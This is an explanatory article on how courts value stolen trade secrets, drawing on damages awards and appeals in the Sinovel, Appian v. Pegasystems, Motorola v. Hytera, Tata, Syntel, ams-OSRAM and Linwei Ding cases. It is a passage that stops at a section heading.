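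Getting Sinovel into court took years. According to Chief Judge Wood's appeals court opinion, prosecutors delivered the summons to Sinovel's Texas subsidiary. Sinovel argued that this was not valid notice to the Chinese parent. The appeals court dismissed its appeal in July 2015 (ISBA's *U.S. v. Sinovel Wind Group Co., Ltd* (2015)), and the trial began two and a half years later. Private plaintiffs face a similar obstacle. In 2026 the same appeals court limited the use of email to notify Chinese defendants of a lawsuit, according to Goldman's *Seventh Circuit Limits Email Service to Chinese SAD Scheme Defendants*. Morrison Foerster's *Seventh Circuit Joins Second Circuit in Holding* (2026) advises plaintiffs to plan from the start how they will serve a company in mainland China.

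AMSC also sued in China, where Sinovel's assets were. Courts in Beijing and Hainan dismissed AMSC's copyright cases for lack of evidence, and its trade-secret claim, first filed in 2011, was still undecided in 2017. Sinovel's backers included the son of a former Chinese premier, and the Center for American Progress thought such connections had made the company "almost untouchable".

The delay made matters worse because Sinovel was running out of money. IPWatchdog reported that Sinovel's available cash had fallen below $100 million by the time of the settlement, and concluded that AMSC had probably done well in the circumstances. In December 2018, the month it finished paying AMSC, Sinovel proposed to settle a 72 million yuan (about $10 million) debt to another supplier by handing over a subsidiary and a stake in a wind farm (大连重工's *关于深圳证券交易所问询函的回复公告* (2019)).

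The terms of the settlement suggest that AMSC was worried about getting paid. Sinovel's former chairman personally guaranteed the second instalment, and Sinovel would lose its licence if it defaulted. Any dispute would go to arbitrators in Hong Kong rather than to an American judge. AMSC also promised to ask prosecutors to consider dropping the charges against two Sinovel employees, and the court put Sinovel on probation until it paid. These terms gave Sinovel reasons to pay that were unrelated to the software.

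The difficulty of collecting from Sinovel better explains the size of the payment. If AMSC could never have collected more than Sinovel's $100 million in cash, it had little reason to hold out for a larger judgment, and it would have accepted about the same settlement whether the software was worth $100 million or $1 billion to Sinovel. The $57.5 million payment is therefore not good evidence that the software was worth little, though it doesn't rule that out.

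The prices Sinovel paid for software before the theft would be a better guide to what the stolen software was worth, and a sound basis for a reasonable royalty. The settlement lists several contracts from 2006 and 2007 that covered software separately from components, but neither company has published the prices with the settlement.

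## Appian v. Pegasystems and Motorola v. Hytera: large software verdicts on appeal

A judge estimated the harm in the Sinovel case, but juries set the damages in two other software cases. A Virginia jury awarded the software company Appian $2.036 billion in 2022, and a federal jury in Illinois awarded the radio maker Motorola Solutions $764.6 million in 2020. Both juries based damages largely on what the defendant gained from its sales. Appeals courts have since thrown out Appian's award and ordered a cut to Motorola's.

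### How Appian won $2.036 billion

Appian and Pegasystems (Pega) sell competing software for business process management, which companies use to organise routine work such as approving loans. According to Justia's *Appian Corporation v. Pegasystems*, someone with access to Appian's platform through a government contractor secretly worked for Pega as a consultant. The consultant gave Pega tutorials, internal documents and live presentations, which Pega used to develop its products and to target Appian's weaknesses when competing for customers. Appian found out years later from the consultant's handler at Pega, who had come to work for Appian.

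In Pega's milder account, the consultant gave occasional demonstrations over 18 months and could see only what thousands of other users saw. Pega also objects that some of the alleged secrets were flaws in Appian's platform, which it thinks customers should know about.

A copied feature might help Pega sell its software to any customer, but knowing a flaw in Appian's platform helps only when a customer is choosing between the two companies. A careful estimate of Pega's gain would therefore depend on which customers Pega won and why.

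Under the jury instruction reproduced by the law firm Saul Ewing (2026), Appian was entitled to Pega's net profits but had to prove only Pega's sales. Pega had to prove which sales had nothing to do with the secrets and which expenses to deduct. If Pega proved neither, the jury could treat all of its sales as profit from the theft.

Pega wanted to show that many of its sales were in areas where Appian did not compete. The trial judge excluded that evidence because of how Pega had answered one of Appian's written questions before trial, so Pega had to separate its sales without some of the evidence it needed.

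The same jury awarded Appian $1 under Virginia's computer crime law. Pega says Appian had agreed to that sum, so it was a token amount rather than a competing estimate of the harm. All but $1 of the award therefore depended on the instruction about trade-secret damages.

### Why Virginia's courts ordered a new trial

The Court of Appeals of Virginia reversed the award on July 30, 2024, mainly because of the jury instruction on the burden of proof. Virginia's trade-secret statute requires the plaintiff to prove that the theft caused the defendant's enrichment (Greenberg Traurig, *Virginia Appeals Court Reverses $2 Billion Trade Secret Verdict*), and proof of total sales does not establish that. The court thought the instruction had greatly increased the chance of a "runaway damages verdict" (quoted in Mondaq, *Virginia Court of Appeals Reverses Record $2 Billion Verdict*).

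The appeals court found other errors that matter for estimating what the secrets were worth. The trial judge had excluded earlier versions of Pega's software because they were on a different laptop from the one Pega had provided before trial. Pega wanted to use them to show that it had copied nothing. If Pega already had a feature, it would have gained little from learning how Appian's version worked.

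The trial judge had also told the jury that the number of people with access to Appian's platform was irrelevant. But a rival can usually learn a secret lawfully more easily when thousands of customers can see it, which limits what the rival would pay for it. The information could still qualify as secret if those customers had promised to keep it confidential.

The Supreme Court of Virginia agreed with the appeals court on January 8, 2026. It also held that Appian had presented enough evidence for a jury to find misappropriation (University of Richmond, *Appian Corporation v. Pegasystems*, 2026), so Pega did not get the case dismissed. *Appian-Pega lawsuit gets Fairfax retrial* (Andrews, 2026) reported in March that the case had returned to Fairfax County for a retrial. The new jury will hear evidence that the first one did not, and could award any amount, or nothing.

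Until then Pega owes Appian nothing for the secrets, but the dispute has still cost it money. In August 2026 Pega settled investors' claims over their losses for an undisclosed amount (World IP Review's *Pega settles with investors for undisclosed sum in Appian fallout* (2026)).

### A tenth of the advantage

Apportionment, or working out how much of the profit came from the secrets, would have been the hardest part of valuing Appian's secrets even with a different jury instruction. Suppose a product brings in $300 million and costs $200 million to make and sell, leaving a profit of $100 million. If all of that profit comes from the advantage that makes customers buy the product, and a stolen component accounts for a tenth of that advantage, the component's share is $10 million.

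In practice, nobody knows that the share is a tenth. Suppose the company can prove its costs and show that $60 million of the profit came from customers who never used the component, but neither side can show how much of the other $40 million the component brought in. The award then depends on who has the burden of proof and which evidence the judge allows.

| What happens at trial | Award ($ million) |
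|---|---|
| The plaintiff must isolate the component's contribution and cannot | 0 |
| Both sides somehow learn the true contribution | 10 |
| The defendant must separate the profit, and proves its costs and the $60 million | 40 |
| The defendant must separate the profit, but proves only its costs | 100 |
| The defendant must separate the profit, and proves nothing | 300 |

With maximum exemplary damages, the plaintiff in the last row would collect $900 million for a component that contributed $10 million.

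The first row roughly matches a case that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in early 2026. A jury had awarded about $75 million for stolen business information. The trial judge set the award aside because the plaintiff had attributed the defendant's wider commercial success to the secrets, and the appeals court agreed. The plaintiff kept an injunction but received no damages, according to ALTO Litigation's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*. Zero is no better an estimate of the secrets' worth than $75 million, because it reflects only the plaintiff's failure to show what part of the $75 million was due to the secrets.

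Ford raised a similar objection to a much smaller award. A jury found that it had misappropriated a supplier's trade secrets and awarded $13.2 million in profits from a vehicle interface module. At a hearing in October 2026, Sixth Circuit judges asked whether the award included profits from features unrelated to the disputed technology, but the question was not settled there (Law360's *6th Circ. Weighs Ford's $13M Trade Secrets Verdict*).

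Appeals sometimes favour the plaintiff. A 2026 Federal Circuit ruling gave a software company a chance at larger damages in its dispute with Ford, according to Law360's *The Biggest Trade Secret Rulings Of 2026* (2026). In June the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review a $168 million judgment, based on saved development costs, against Tata Consultancy Services (Law360's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge To $168M Trade Secret Award*).

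A product's dependence on the stolen component is a weak reason to reject apportionment, because most products have many parts they cannot work without. A plaintiff might argue that there would have been no sales without the component, so the whole $100 million is due to the theft. But if the product has ten such parts, then by the same reasoning each part would account for $100 million, or $1 billion in total.

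As with Birch's coating, what a thief would pay for the component depends on how much money and time it would take to develop a substitute. An apportioned award of $10 million could therefore be far below or well above the component's value to the thief.

### Should the thief bear the uncertainty?

Plaintiffs have a good reply to this. Appian argued that Pega has all the evidence about its own sales, so Pega should have to show which were unrelated to the theft. It added that Pega had itself called for this kind of burden-shifting in other trade-secret litigation.

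A deliberate thief usually knows best how it used the secret, and it decides what records to keep. SK Innovation deleted so many documents that it was hard to check how long its engineers would have needed without LG's battery secrets. If missing evidence always reduced the award, thieves would have a reason to destroy evidence.

Deterrence is another argument for erring in the plaintiff's favour, because larger awards partly correct for thefts that nobody discovers. Suppose a thief expects to gain $10 million from a secret and has a one in four chance of being caught and losing in court. If the award only takes back the gain, the thief pays $2.5 million on average and still comes out $7.5 million ahead. The award would have to be $40 million to remove the incentive, which is more than even triple damages would provide.

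These are good reasons to make the thief pay more, but they don't make the award a better estimate of the secret's value. When the defendant has the burden of proof, damages based on its profits include any profit it failed to prove was unrelated to the secret, so they are roughly an upper limit on what it earned from the secret. They are closer to a lower limit when the burden is on the plaintiff, because they include only the profit it could prove came from the secret. Both limits depend on the judge letting each side present its evidence, which did not happen at Pega's trial. Neither includes what the secret might earn in future.

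### Motorola's radios

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, divides the burden of proof differently from Virginia. The plaintiff must prove the sales and profits that resulted from the theft, and the burden then shifts to the defendant, as in copyright cases (Faegre Drinker's *Trade Secret Remedies After Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corp. Ltd* (2024)). Motorola's lawsuit against Hytera, a Chinese rival, is an example of a large award reviewed under that rule.

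IP Update's *Message Received* reports that Motorola had spent years and tens of millions of dollars developing trade secrets for its high-end digital two-way radios. Hytera, which was struggling to build its own, hired three Motorola engineers by offering them high pay in exchange for Motorola's information. Before leaving Motorola, the engineers downloaded thousands of files, including source code. Hytera's new radios were functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's.

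According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Hytera admitted the theft on appeal, which the Seventh Circuit called the "most startling fact" about the case. Hytera's sales are also easier to connect to the stolen material than Pega's. Hytera took much of what makes a radio work after failing to solve the problems itself. Pega already had an established product and says it already offered the features in dispute. Hytera still contributed factories, sales staff and customer relationships, so its profits on these radios were not due entirely to Motorola's secrets.

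The award has shrunk several times since the 2020 verdict. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024) gives the jury's figure, and most of the later figures come from Motorola Solutions' *Q2 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors.

| Stage | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Jury's verdict, 2020 | 764.6 |
| Award after the trial court's reduction | 543.7 |
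| The same award with interest, costs and lawyers' fees | 631.6 |
| Trade-secret damages upheld on appeal, 2024 | 407.4 |
| Compensatory part of those damages | 135.8 |
| Paid towards the judgment by July 4, 2026 | 232 |

The trial court reduced the award by $220.9 million. It would have cut about that much by removing a single $73.6 million item, such as research costs that overlapped with Hytera's profits, and punitive damages of twice that amount.

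Of the $543.7 million that remained, $136.3 million was for copyright infringement and $407.4 million for trade secrets. The trade-secret award was made up of $135.8 million in compensation and $271.6 million in punitive damages, according to Urgent Communications' *Federal appeals court reduces Hytera payment to Motorola Solutions, permanent-injunction consideration*. So two-thirds of the trade-secret award is punitive, and the compensation, which measures Hytera's gain, is less than a fifth of the original verdict.

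Even $135.8 million is more than the tens of millions Motorola spent on research, so a valuation based on development cost would have been lower, although it would also have excluded what Hytera's own business added to the profits.

### Sales outside the United States

One issue on appeal was whether Motorola could claim the profits from Hytera's radio sales outside the United States, which were worldwide. In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit ruled opposite ways for the two kinds of damages. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a plaintiff can recover for sales anywhere if the theft caused them and an act furthering the misappropriation took place in the United States (Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2024)). The court therefore left the trade-secret award intact.

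Copyright law is stricter about foreign sales. Motorola had not proved that Hytera's foreign sales resulted from copyright infringement inside the United States, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality*. The appeals court therefore told the trial court to reduce the $136.3 million copyright award. As of July 2026, the trial court had not set a new figure.

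The trade-secret rule, which can count foreign sales, better reflects what a secret is worth to an international thief. Suppose a company makes $100 million in profit from stolen technology, with 15 percent of its sales in the United States at the same margin as elsewhere. Counting only American sales would put its profit at $15 million, but the company would have based what it was willing to pay for the technology on all its sales. The rule also makes awards harder to compare over time, because plaintiffs can now seek foreign profits that earlier plaintiffs may have thought they couldn't recover.

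### What Hytera has paid

Motorola waited years for most of its money. Two of Hytera's American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in 2020, the year of the verdict. Motorola recorded only about $15 million from the judgment before 2025, according to the yearly figures in *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (Wolf, 2026).

In January 2025 Hytera pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal Motorola's trade secrets, and it paid $157 million towards the judgment that year. Motorola received $141 million of that after withholding taxes (Motorola Solutions' *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026)). Hytera paid another $60 million in the first half of 2026, which brought the total to $232 million, or 37 percent of the $631.6 million judgment. The timing suggests that Hytera took the debt more seriously once it faced a criminal sentence, though the courts were also putting other pressure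 on it when it pleaded guilty.

The sentence, on March 5, 2026, included five years of probation. As a condition of probation, Hytera must pay Motorola $100 million a year, starting in 2026, until it has paid the civil judgment. If all its payments from the first half of 2026 count toward that year's $100 million, it owes another $40 million by the end of December. At $100 million a year, Hytera will finish paying between 2028 and 2030, before any further interest, depending mainly on the copyright damages. It also owes the government a $50 million fine, due only after it has paid Motorola.

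The sentencing judge found that the theft had cost Motorola $214 million in profits, which allows an unusual comparison between the owner's loss and the thief's gain. If both figures cover the same sales, Motorola lost about 58 percent more than the $135.8 million Hytera gained. Hytera may have gained less than Motorola lost because it charged lower prices to win customers. But the figures may cover different years, and counting some of the copyright damages as Hytera's gain would shrink or close the gap.

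Hytera did not have to pay the $214 million separately, because the judge found that its earlier payments covered that amount. Motorola has appealed the sentencing order.

Besides the judgment, Hytera must pay royalties for continuing to use the technology. In July 2022 the trial court set them at $80.32 for each radio and $378.16 for each repeater, a device that extends a radio's range (TipRanks' *District Court rules Hytera continues to use Motorola Solutions trade secrets*). The order covers radios sold from July 2019 onwards, and Motorola received $61 million under it in 2024. With the $232 million, that makes $293 million, which Wolf calls nearly half of the original award. But the royalties are for later sales, so they do not reduce what Hytera owes on the verdict.

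The royalty is closer than the verdict to a price for the technology, because it includes no punitive damages and rises only with use. But a judge set it after the theft, and Hytera paid only after being held in contempt.

Hytera has since redesigned its radios and disputes that the new models still use Motorola's secrets. The trial court ruled that they do, and Hytera has reported about $116 million in royalties on the new models. At a hearing in July 2026, the Seventh Circuit judges seemed unsure that Motorola was entitled to this money (Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*). If the redesign did remove the secrets, the time and money it took would be good evidence of what Hytera would have had to spend to make its radios without them.

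## Tata and Syntel: saved development costs as the measure of damages

A finished redesign like Hytera's can show how much a thief saved by stealing, but courts rarely have one. Experts usually start from what the owner spent on research and treat that as the cost the thief avoided. Three software companies won large awards this way. Epic Systems and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) both sued Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company. Epic kept $280 million and CSC kept $168 million, including punitive damages. TriZetto won $285 million in saved costs from Syntel, a former subcontractor, but lost all of it on appeal.

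### Epic's $140 million spreadsheet

Epic sells health-record software. Tata had a competing program, Med Mantra, that it wanted to sell in the United States. It used Epic's secrets to make a spreadsheet comparing the two programs, hoping to fill gaps in Med Mantra and win one of Epic's clients. It did not get the client, according to a later appeals court opinion reprinted in TriZetto's *Appendix* (2023).

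A Wisconsin jury awarded Epic $940 million against Tata, which the courts eventually cut to $280 million, as Jenner & Block's *Jury Orders Tata to Pay $210 Million for Trade Secret Misappropriation* recounts. Half of that was for the development costs Tata saved, and half was punitive damages. The Seventh Circuit upheld the award for saved costs in 2020 because the secrets had given Tata a "significant head start". Yet Epic had suffered no economic harm, and an injunction barred Tata from using the secrets. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Declines Solving Circuit Split on Awarding Avoided Costs* (2023) adds that Tata gained no actual benefit from them.

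The $140 million is therefore the cost of research that Tata might have skipped if it had gone on to build a better product. Even then, it probably overstates the saving, because engineers can learn what to build from a comparison of two programs but still have to write the code.

### How TriZetto's $285 million became $70 million

TriZetto's main product, Facets, handles claims and billing for American health insurers. Installing and upgrading it takes a lot of skilled labour, and in 2010 TriZetto hired Syntel to do some of this work. From 2012 Syntel could also compete for the work, but it could not use TriZetto's confidential material to do so. The companies fell out in 2014, but Syntel kept using the material. A jury found that it had misappropriated 104 secrets, including software, tools and manuals. A court-ordered search of Syntel's computers showed that it was building a library of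 these secrets for future jobs.

TriZetto had spent more than $500 million developing Facets. Its expert counted only the spending from 2004 to 2014, left out work that clients had paid for, and arrived at $284.9 million. Syntel offered no estimate of its own, and the jury accepted TriZetto's in full.

But Syntel used the secrets for an upgrade at one insurer, UnitedHealth Group, and never built or sold a rival to Facets. Its profit was $823,899, and the supposed saving was about 346 times as much. TriZetto also let other service companies use its material, often for free, and Syntel's lawyers argued that Syntel could have signed the same kind of access agreement. A company that only wants to service a program has no reason to spend $285 million rebuilding it. However, the profit from one job probably understates what the secrets were worth to Syntel, because there was evidence that it hoped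 to make $1 billion with them.

On May 25, 2023, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, struck down the $284.9 million award. The trial judge then threw out another $201 million the jury had awarded under New York law and copyright law, according to *Atos Defeats $201 Million Damages Award on Remand in Trade Secrets Dispute*, by Syntel's lawyers at Paul, Weiss.

At the first trial, TriZetto's expert put its lost profits at $8.5 million, counting only the UnitedHealth upgrade. At a retrial in 2025, TriZetto used a different measure, arguing that Syntel had marketed itself as a cheaper alternative and so forced TriZetto to cut its prices for other clients as well. TriZetto normally tied its prices to inflation, so its experts could estimate what it would have charged without the cuts. The second jury awarded nearly $70 million, and the judge upheld the award, as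 Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages Approach in $70 Million Trade-Secret Verdict* (2026) explains.

| Measure of the same theft | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| TriZetto's total research spending on Facets | Over 500 |
| Costs Syntel supposedly saved | 284.9 |
| Royalty under New York law, set at half the saved costs | 142.4 |
| TriZetto's lost profits, second trial | 70.0 |
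| TriZetto's lost profits, first trial | 8.5 |
| Syntel's profit | 0.8 |

In March 2026 the judge ordered Syntel to pay $236.9 million, including $140 million in punitive damages, according to *Decision of the US District Court for the Southern District* (2026) by Syntel's parent company, Atos Group. The sum isn't final because Atos has said it will appeal, according to a headline listed with Reuters' *Atos Says NY Court Ordered Syntel To Pay $236.9 Million To Cognizant/Trizetto*.

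### Pricing CSC's insurance software

Of the three cases, CSC's against Tata has the most detailed damages calculation, and Tata actually used the secrets to develop a product. Judge Higginson (2025) recounts the facts in the Fifth Circuit's opinion, *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited*. CSC licensed two life-insurance programs, Vantage and CyberLife, to the insurer Transamerica. Tata maintained them under terms that let it use CSC's material only for Transamerica's benefit.

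When Transamerica decided to replace the programs, Tata won the contract with a $2.6 billion bid. Tata's own program, BaNCS, was not yet ready for the American market. Tata hired more than 2,200 Transamerica employees, some of whom passed CSC's source code and manuals to the team developing BaNCS. CSC found out in March 2019, when someone mistakenly copied one of its employees into an email chain in which the BaNCS team was trying to work out how Vantage calculated rates of return.

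The trial judge's findings, attached to Tata Consultancy Services' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), show how CSC's expert, Brian Napper, estimated what Tata had saved. Napper began with what earlier owners had paid for the two programs in 1993 and added CSC's later labour costs. Another expert estimated what share of each program consisted of the kinds of functions Tata wanted, such as calculations and business rules. Napper then deducted what Tata expected to spend on the same functions itself.

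| Step | CyberLife ($ million) | Vantage ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the software in 1993 | 10.6 | 23.6 | 34.2 |
| CSC's labour costs from 2000 | 60.7 | 18.8 | 79.5 |
| Total cost | 71.3 | 42.4 | 113.7 |
| Share made up of the relevant functions | 64.9% | 39.3% | |
| Cost of those functions | 46.3 | 16.7 | 63.0 |
| Tata's own expected costs | | | −6.8 |
| Saved costs | | | 56.2 |

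This apportionment is much more careful than the one Waymo's expert attempted, and it halved the total. It also leaves out some costs, because CSC had no development records from before 2000. But the method values old work at its original cost. The versions Tata saw dated from 2003 and 2010, and Tata took the secrets around 2017 and 2018. The judge found no credible evidence that the secrets had lost value by then, and one of CSC's experts testified that the programs' age and proven stability made them more valuable. That is a good reason to think the software was still worth having, but it does not show that rebuilding it in 2018 would have cost as much as building it the first time.

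Napper checked the result by estimating the profit Tata expected from the parts of the Transamerica contract that depended on the secrets. The estimate was about $55 million, almost the same as the saved costs.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on a low discount rate. The expected profits came to $59.3 million over 15 years, and Napper discounted them at only 0.9 percent a year, the rate on nearly riskless government debt. If the profits arrived evenly, a rate of 10 percent would reduce their present value to about $30 million. The profits were risky, since Transamerica later ended its relationship with Tata. But Tata wanted Transamerica as its first big American client, so the contract could have been worth more to Tata than the profits it expected from Transamerica alone.

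An advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge, recommended $210 million. The judge awarded $56.2 million in saved costs and twice that in punitive damages, for a total of $168.5 million. Tata did not challenge the calculation of saved costs on appeal. In June 2026 CSC's parent company, DXC Technology, announced in *DXC Collects $213,560,494.98 in Landmark IP Theft Case From TCS* (2026) that it had collected the award with interest. The saved costs, which measure what Tata gained from the secrets, are only about a quarter of the amount collected.

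### Is the research budget the thief's gain?

The Fifth Circuit upheld CSC's award by measuring what the thief gained, regardless of what the owner lost. If a company avoids $1 million of research by stealing a secret and keeps using it, making the company pay $1 million puts it where it would have been had it done the research itself. In its strongest form, this view implies that a thief's gain equals the whole research budget on the day of the theft.

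The Second Circuit asked whether Syntel had harmed TriZetto beyond the profits TriZetto lost, and found that it had not. TriZetto still had its secrets, Facets had become more valuable, and the injunction stopped Syntel from profiting any further. The court reasoned that making Syntel also pay for the research would punish it, and the law already provides separately for punitive damages. For the same reason, the court declined to follow the Epic decision. It also rejected the reasoning of a federal judge who had let the door maker JELD-WEN seek saved costs from a company that had only explored building a rival factory.

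A hypothetical trade secret, a program for scheduling airline crews, cost its owner $100 million to develop over ten years. A competent rival could write an equivalent today for $30 million because programming tools have improved. Such gaps are becoming more common. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review* says that AI has made it easier than ever to develop competing software.

If a program cost its owner $100 million to develop, but a thief could have lawfully achieved the same result for $30 million, copying it saves the thief $30 million. The owner's $100 million includes spending on work that nobody would need to repeat. Even the instruction given to the Syntel jury defined saved costs as what Syntel would have spent "to achieve the same result". Yet a plaintiff using Napper's method would arrive at $100 million unless someone proved that the work had become cheaper. The same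 problem arises with the cost of training an AI model.

Whether the thief has gained even $30 million depends on whether it gets to use the files. If a court makes it return them unused, it has saved nothing, because it would still have to spend $30 million to launch a program. The Second Circuit's approach is right in that case. But if the thief builds a product from the files, is allowed to keep it, and sells it only to airlines the owner would never have reached, the owner loses no sales and the thief is still $30 million better off. Damages based only on harm to the owner would leave out that gain.

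The two courts disagree less than their language suggests. The Second Circuit left open awarding saved costs where a thief uses a secret to develop a competing product or destroys the secret's value. The Fifth Circuit agreed that a thief should not have to pay for the research and also give up everything it produced. The trial judge had ordered Tata to do both, so the Fifth Circuit narrowed the injunction. Tata may use the version of BaNCS it developed with CSC's secrets, but may not go back to the secrets themselves.

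That makes CSC's $56.2 million closer to a purchase price than Epic's $140 million, because Tata got to keep something in return. But a judge set the amount after the theft, for a product Tata had already built.

An injunction issued after a theft is mostly irrelevant to estimating what the stolen technology was worth. Before the theft, a company that expected to use the scheduling program indefinitely might have paid $30 million for it, plus something for the time saved. If the company is caught and loses the program, its gain falls to zero, but that doesn't mean the program was worth nothing to it. So the Second Circuit's decision isn't evidence that TriZetto's secrets lacked value.

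The Supreme Court has declined to review any of the three cases. It rejected Tata's petition in the Epic case in November 2023 and TriZetto's the same year. In March 2026 Tata asked it to decide, in the CSC case, whether an owner can recover for unjust enrichment without suffering any further harm. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tata Consultancy Services Limited v. Computer Sciences Corporation* (2026) shows that CSC chose not to respond, but the court asked it to. Reuters' *US Supreme Court rejects Tata challenge to $168 million award* (2026) reports that the court declined this case too on June 15.

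A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the disagreement remains. In its petition, Tata says the Seventh Circuit agrees with the Second Circuit, citing the Seventh Circuit's 2024 decision in Motorola's case against Hytera. In that decision, the Seventh Circuit said it agreed with the Second Circuit but still allowed saved costs because Hytera had sold radios made with the secrets. Its earlier Epic decision concerned Wisconsin's law rather than the federal act, although the two laws have nearly identical wording on damages.

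For now, an owner whose secret was stolen but not damaged has a better chance of recovering saved costs in Texas than in New York.

### How long a head start lasts

Saved costs leave out the value of the thief's head start, which shrinks if the information is about to become available anyway. *ams-OSRAM v. Renesas* shows how courts measure a head start. The case concerned light sensors that adjust a screen's brightness. According to Greenberg Traurig, ams-OSRAM gave Renesas confidential information during merger talks in 2004. The talks failed that August, and Renesas quickly began using the information to develop its own sensors. On February 28, 2005, ams-OSRAM released a product that contained the secret. A competitor could have bought one and worked out the design in about a week.

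Renesas did not take the product apart until January 2006, and the jury treated that as the date when Renesas could have learned the secret lawfully. On appeal in 2025, the Federal Circuit moved the date back to the product's release. Information that anyone can readily obtain by lawful means is no longer secret, even if the thief hasn't obtained it that way.

Renesas's advantage continued after that date. A company that knows a design still needs time to turn it into a sensor it can sell, and Renesas had little experience and lagged behind its competitors. The courts accepted a head start of 26 months, partly because Renesas had offered too little evidence of how long it would have needed to compete without the stolen information. Counted from the product's release, the 26 months ran out at the end of April 2007, but they would have lasted until March 2008 if counted from the jury's date.

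The earlier date mattered because only one of two customer approvals for Renesas's sensor came within the corrected head start. A major consumer electronics brand approved the sensor for one product in September 2006 and for another between January and March 2008. The jury had awarded $8.5 million of Renesas's profits. The Federal Circuit allowed ams-OSRAM to claim profits on sales that followed from the 2006 approval, even those made after the head start had ended, because Renesas would not have made those sales without it.

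The same reasoning applies to a secret that others will soon match. As with Birch's coating, the most a thief would pay is the cost it avoids plus the value of the time it gains. Suppose having the scheduling program early is worth $2 million a month to the thief. The table shows how that maximum changes with the thief's lawful alternative.

| Cheapest lawful alternative | Cost avoided ($ million) | Months gained | Most the files are worth to the thief ($ million) |
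|---|---|---|---|
| Develop an equivalent from scratch | 30 | 24 | 78 |
| Wait for the program to go on sale, then study and imitate it | 10 | 12 | 34 |
| Wait for a rival to publish an equivalent for free | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The calculation does not depend on the $100 million the owner spent on development. If a rival is going to give away an equivalent in three months, the thief should pay no more than $6 million.

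As the 2006 approval shows, this limit is too low when a short head start can win customers who then stay for years. If a three-month lead let the thief win an airline that would otherwise have signed with someone else, and that airline brought in another $20 million of profit, the limit in the last row would rise from $6 million to $26 million.

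## AI secrets in court: the Ding prosecution and the company lawsuits

Syntel and Tata used the secrets they took. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI supercomputers but, as far as prosecutors could show, never built anything from them. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted by a US jury of economic espionage involving AI, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge later threw out the economic espionage part of the verdict. The case tests what a court can do when a thief has taken a secret but not yet used it.

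### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he pasted material from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Pasting removed the labels that Google's monitoring software scanned for.

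The uploads began in May 2022 and continued for about a year. They totaled 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated only 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

Those documents described how Google builds and runs the equipment that trains large AI models. Some concerned the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. Others covered its systems for graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys from another company, and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. The rest described software, including the program that assigns tasks to thousands of chips so they work as one supercomputer. Large models don't fit on a single chip, so this coordination largely determines how long training takes. None of the indictment's seven categories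 of secrets consisted of model weights.

### What investors offered

Ding spent much of 2022 and 2023 looking for a job or funding in China, so several sums might indicate what the files were worth to a buyer.

| Sum | Amount | What it would have paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Salary from Rongshu, June 2022 | 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800) | Ding's work as chief technology officer |
| Funding sought, spring 2023 | $5 million to $8 million | A stake in a planned supercomputer business |
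| Investment by MiraclePlus, November 2023 | $300,000 on its standard terms | 7 percent of Ding's start-up |
| Investment discussed by Lingang Group, November 2023 | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | A stake in the same start-up |

Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, also offered a bonus and shares. According to The Wire China's report on the trial, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell its staff about an internal Google library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. Rongshu may therefore have been paying for experience that Ding could lawfully use, as Jinhua may have been when it contributed to the salary of a former Micron engineer.

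In spring 2023 Ding and the chairman pitched their supercomputer project to three large investors, IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures. All three declined. Sinovation saw a market for the product but wanted more detail on how it would work before judging whether it was feasible.

Ding had already copied many documents containing that sort of detail. The rejection might mean that the files were less useful than they looked, but stolen information is also hard to sell. Buyers can't judge the files without seeing them, and once they have, they have less reason to pay. Showing the files also gives the buyer evidence of a crime. So a low offer, or none, doesn't prove that a stolen secret has little value to someone who can use it.

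Ding then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and won a place at MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that trains and funds start-ups. If MiraclePlus paid its usual $300,000 for 7 percent, the deal valued Zhisuan at about $4.3 million. MiraclePlus gives every start-up in the programme the same terms, so this valuation doesn't show what the stolen files were worth.

The offer from Lingang, a state-owned Shanghai company, is known from Ding's message to the founder of MiraclePlus. Lingang would also provide computing power, but only if the founder took part in Ding's company in some form. Lingang seems to have relied more on the founder's judgement than on anything Ding had shown it.

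The investors also had false information. Prosecutors said Ding gave MiraclePlus a reference supposedly from a Google vice president, whose email account Ding had set up himself, and a demonstration video of technology that Google had built. His slides said that Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Anyone who invested was paying for that promise, Ding's skills, and a staff of two full-time employees and one part-time employee.

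### Were the documents worth anything without Google's billions?

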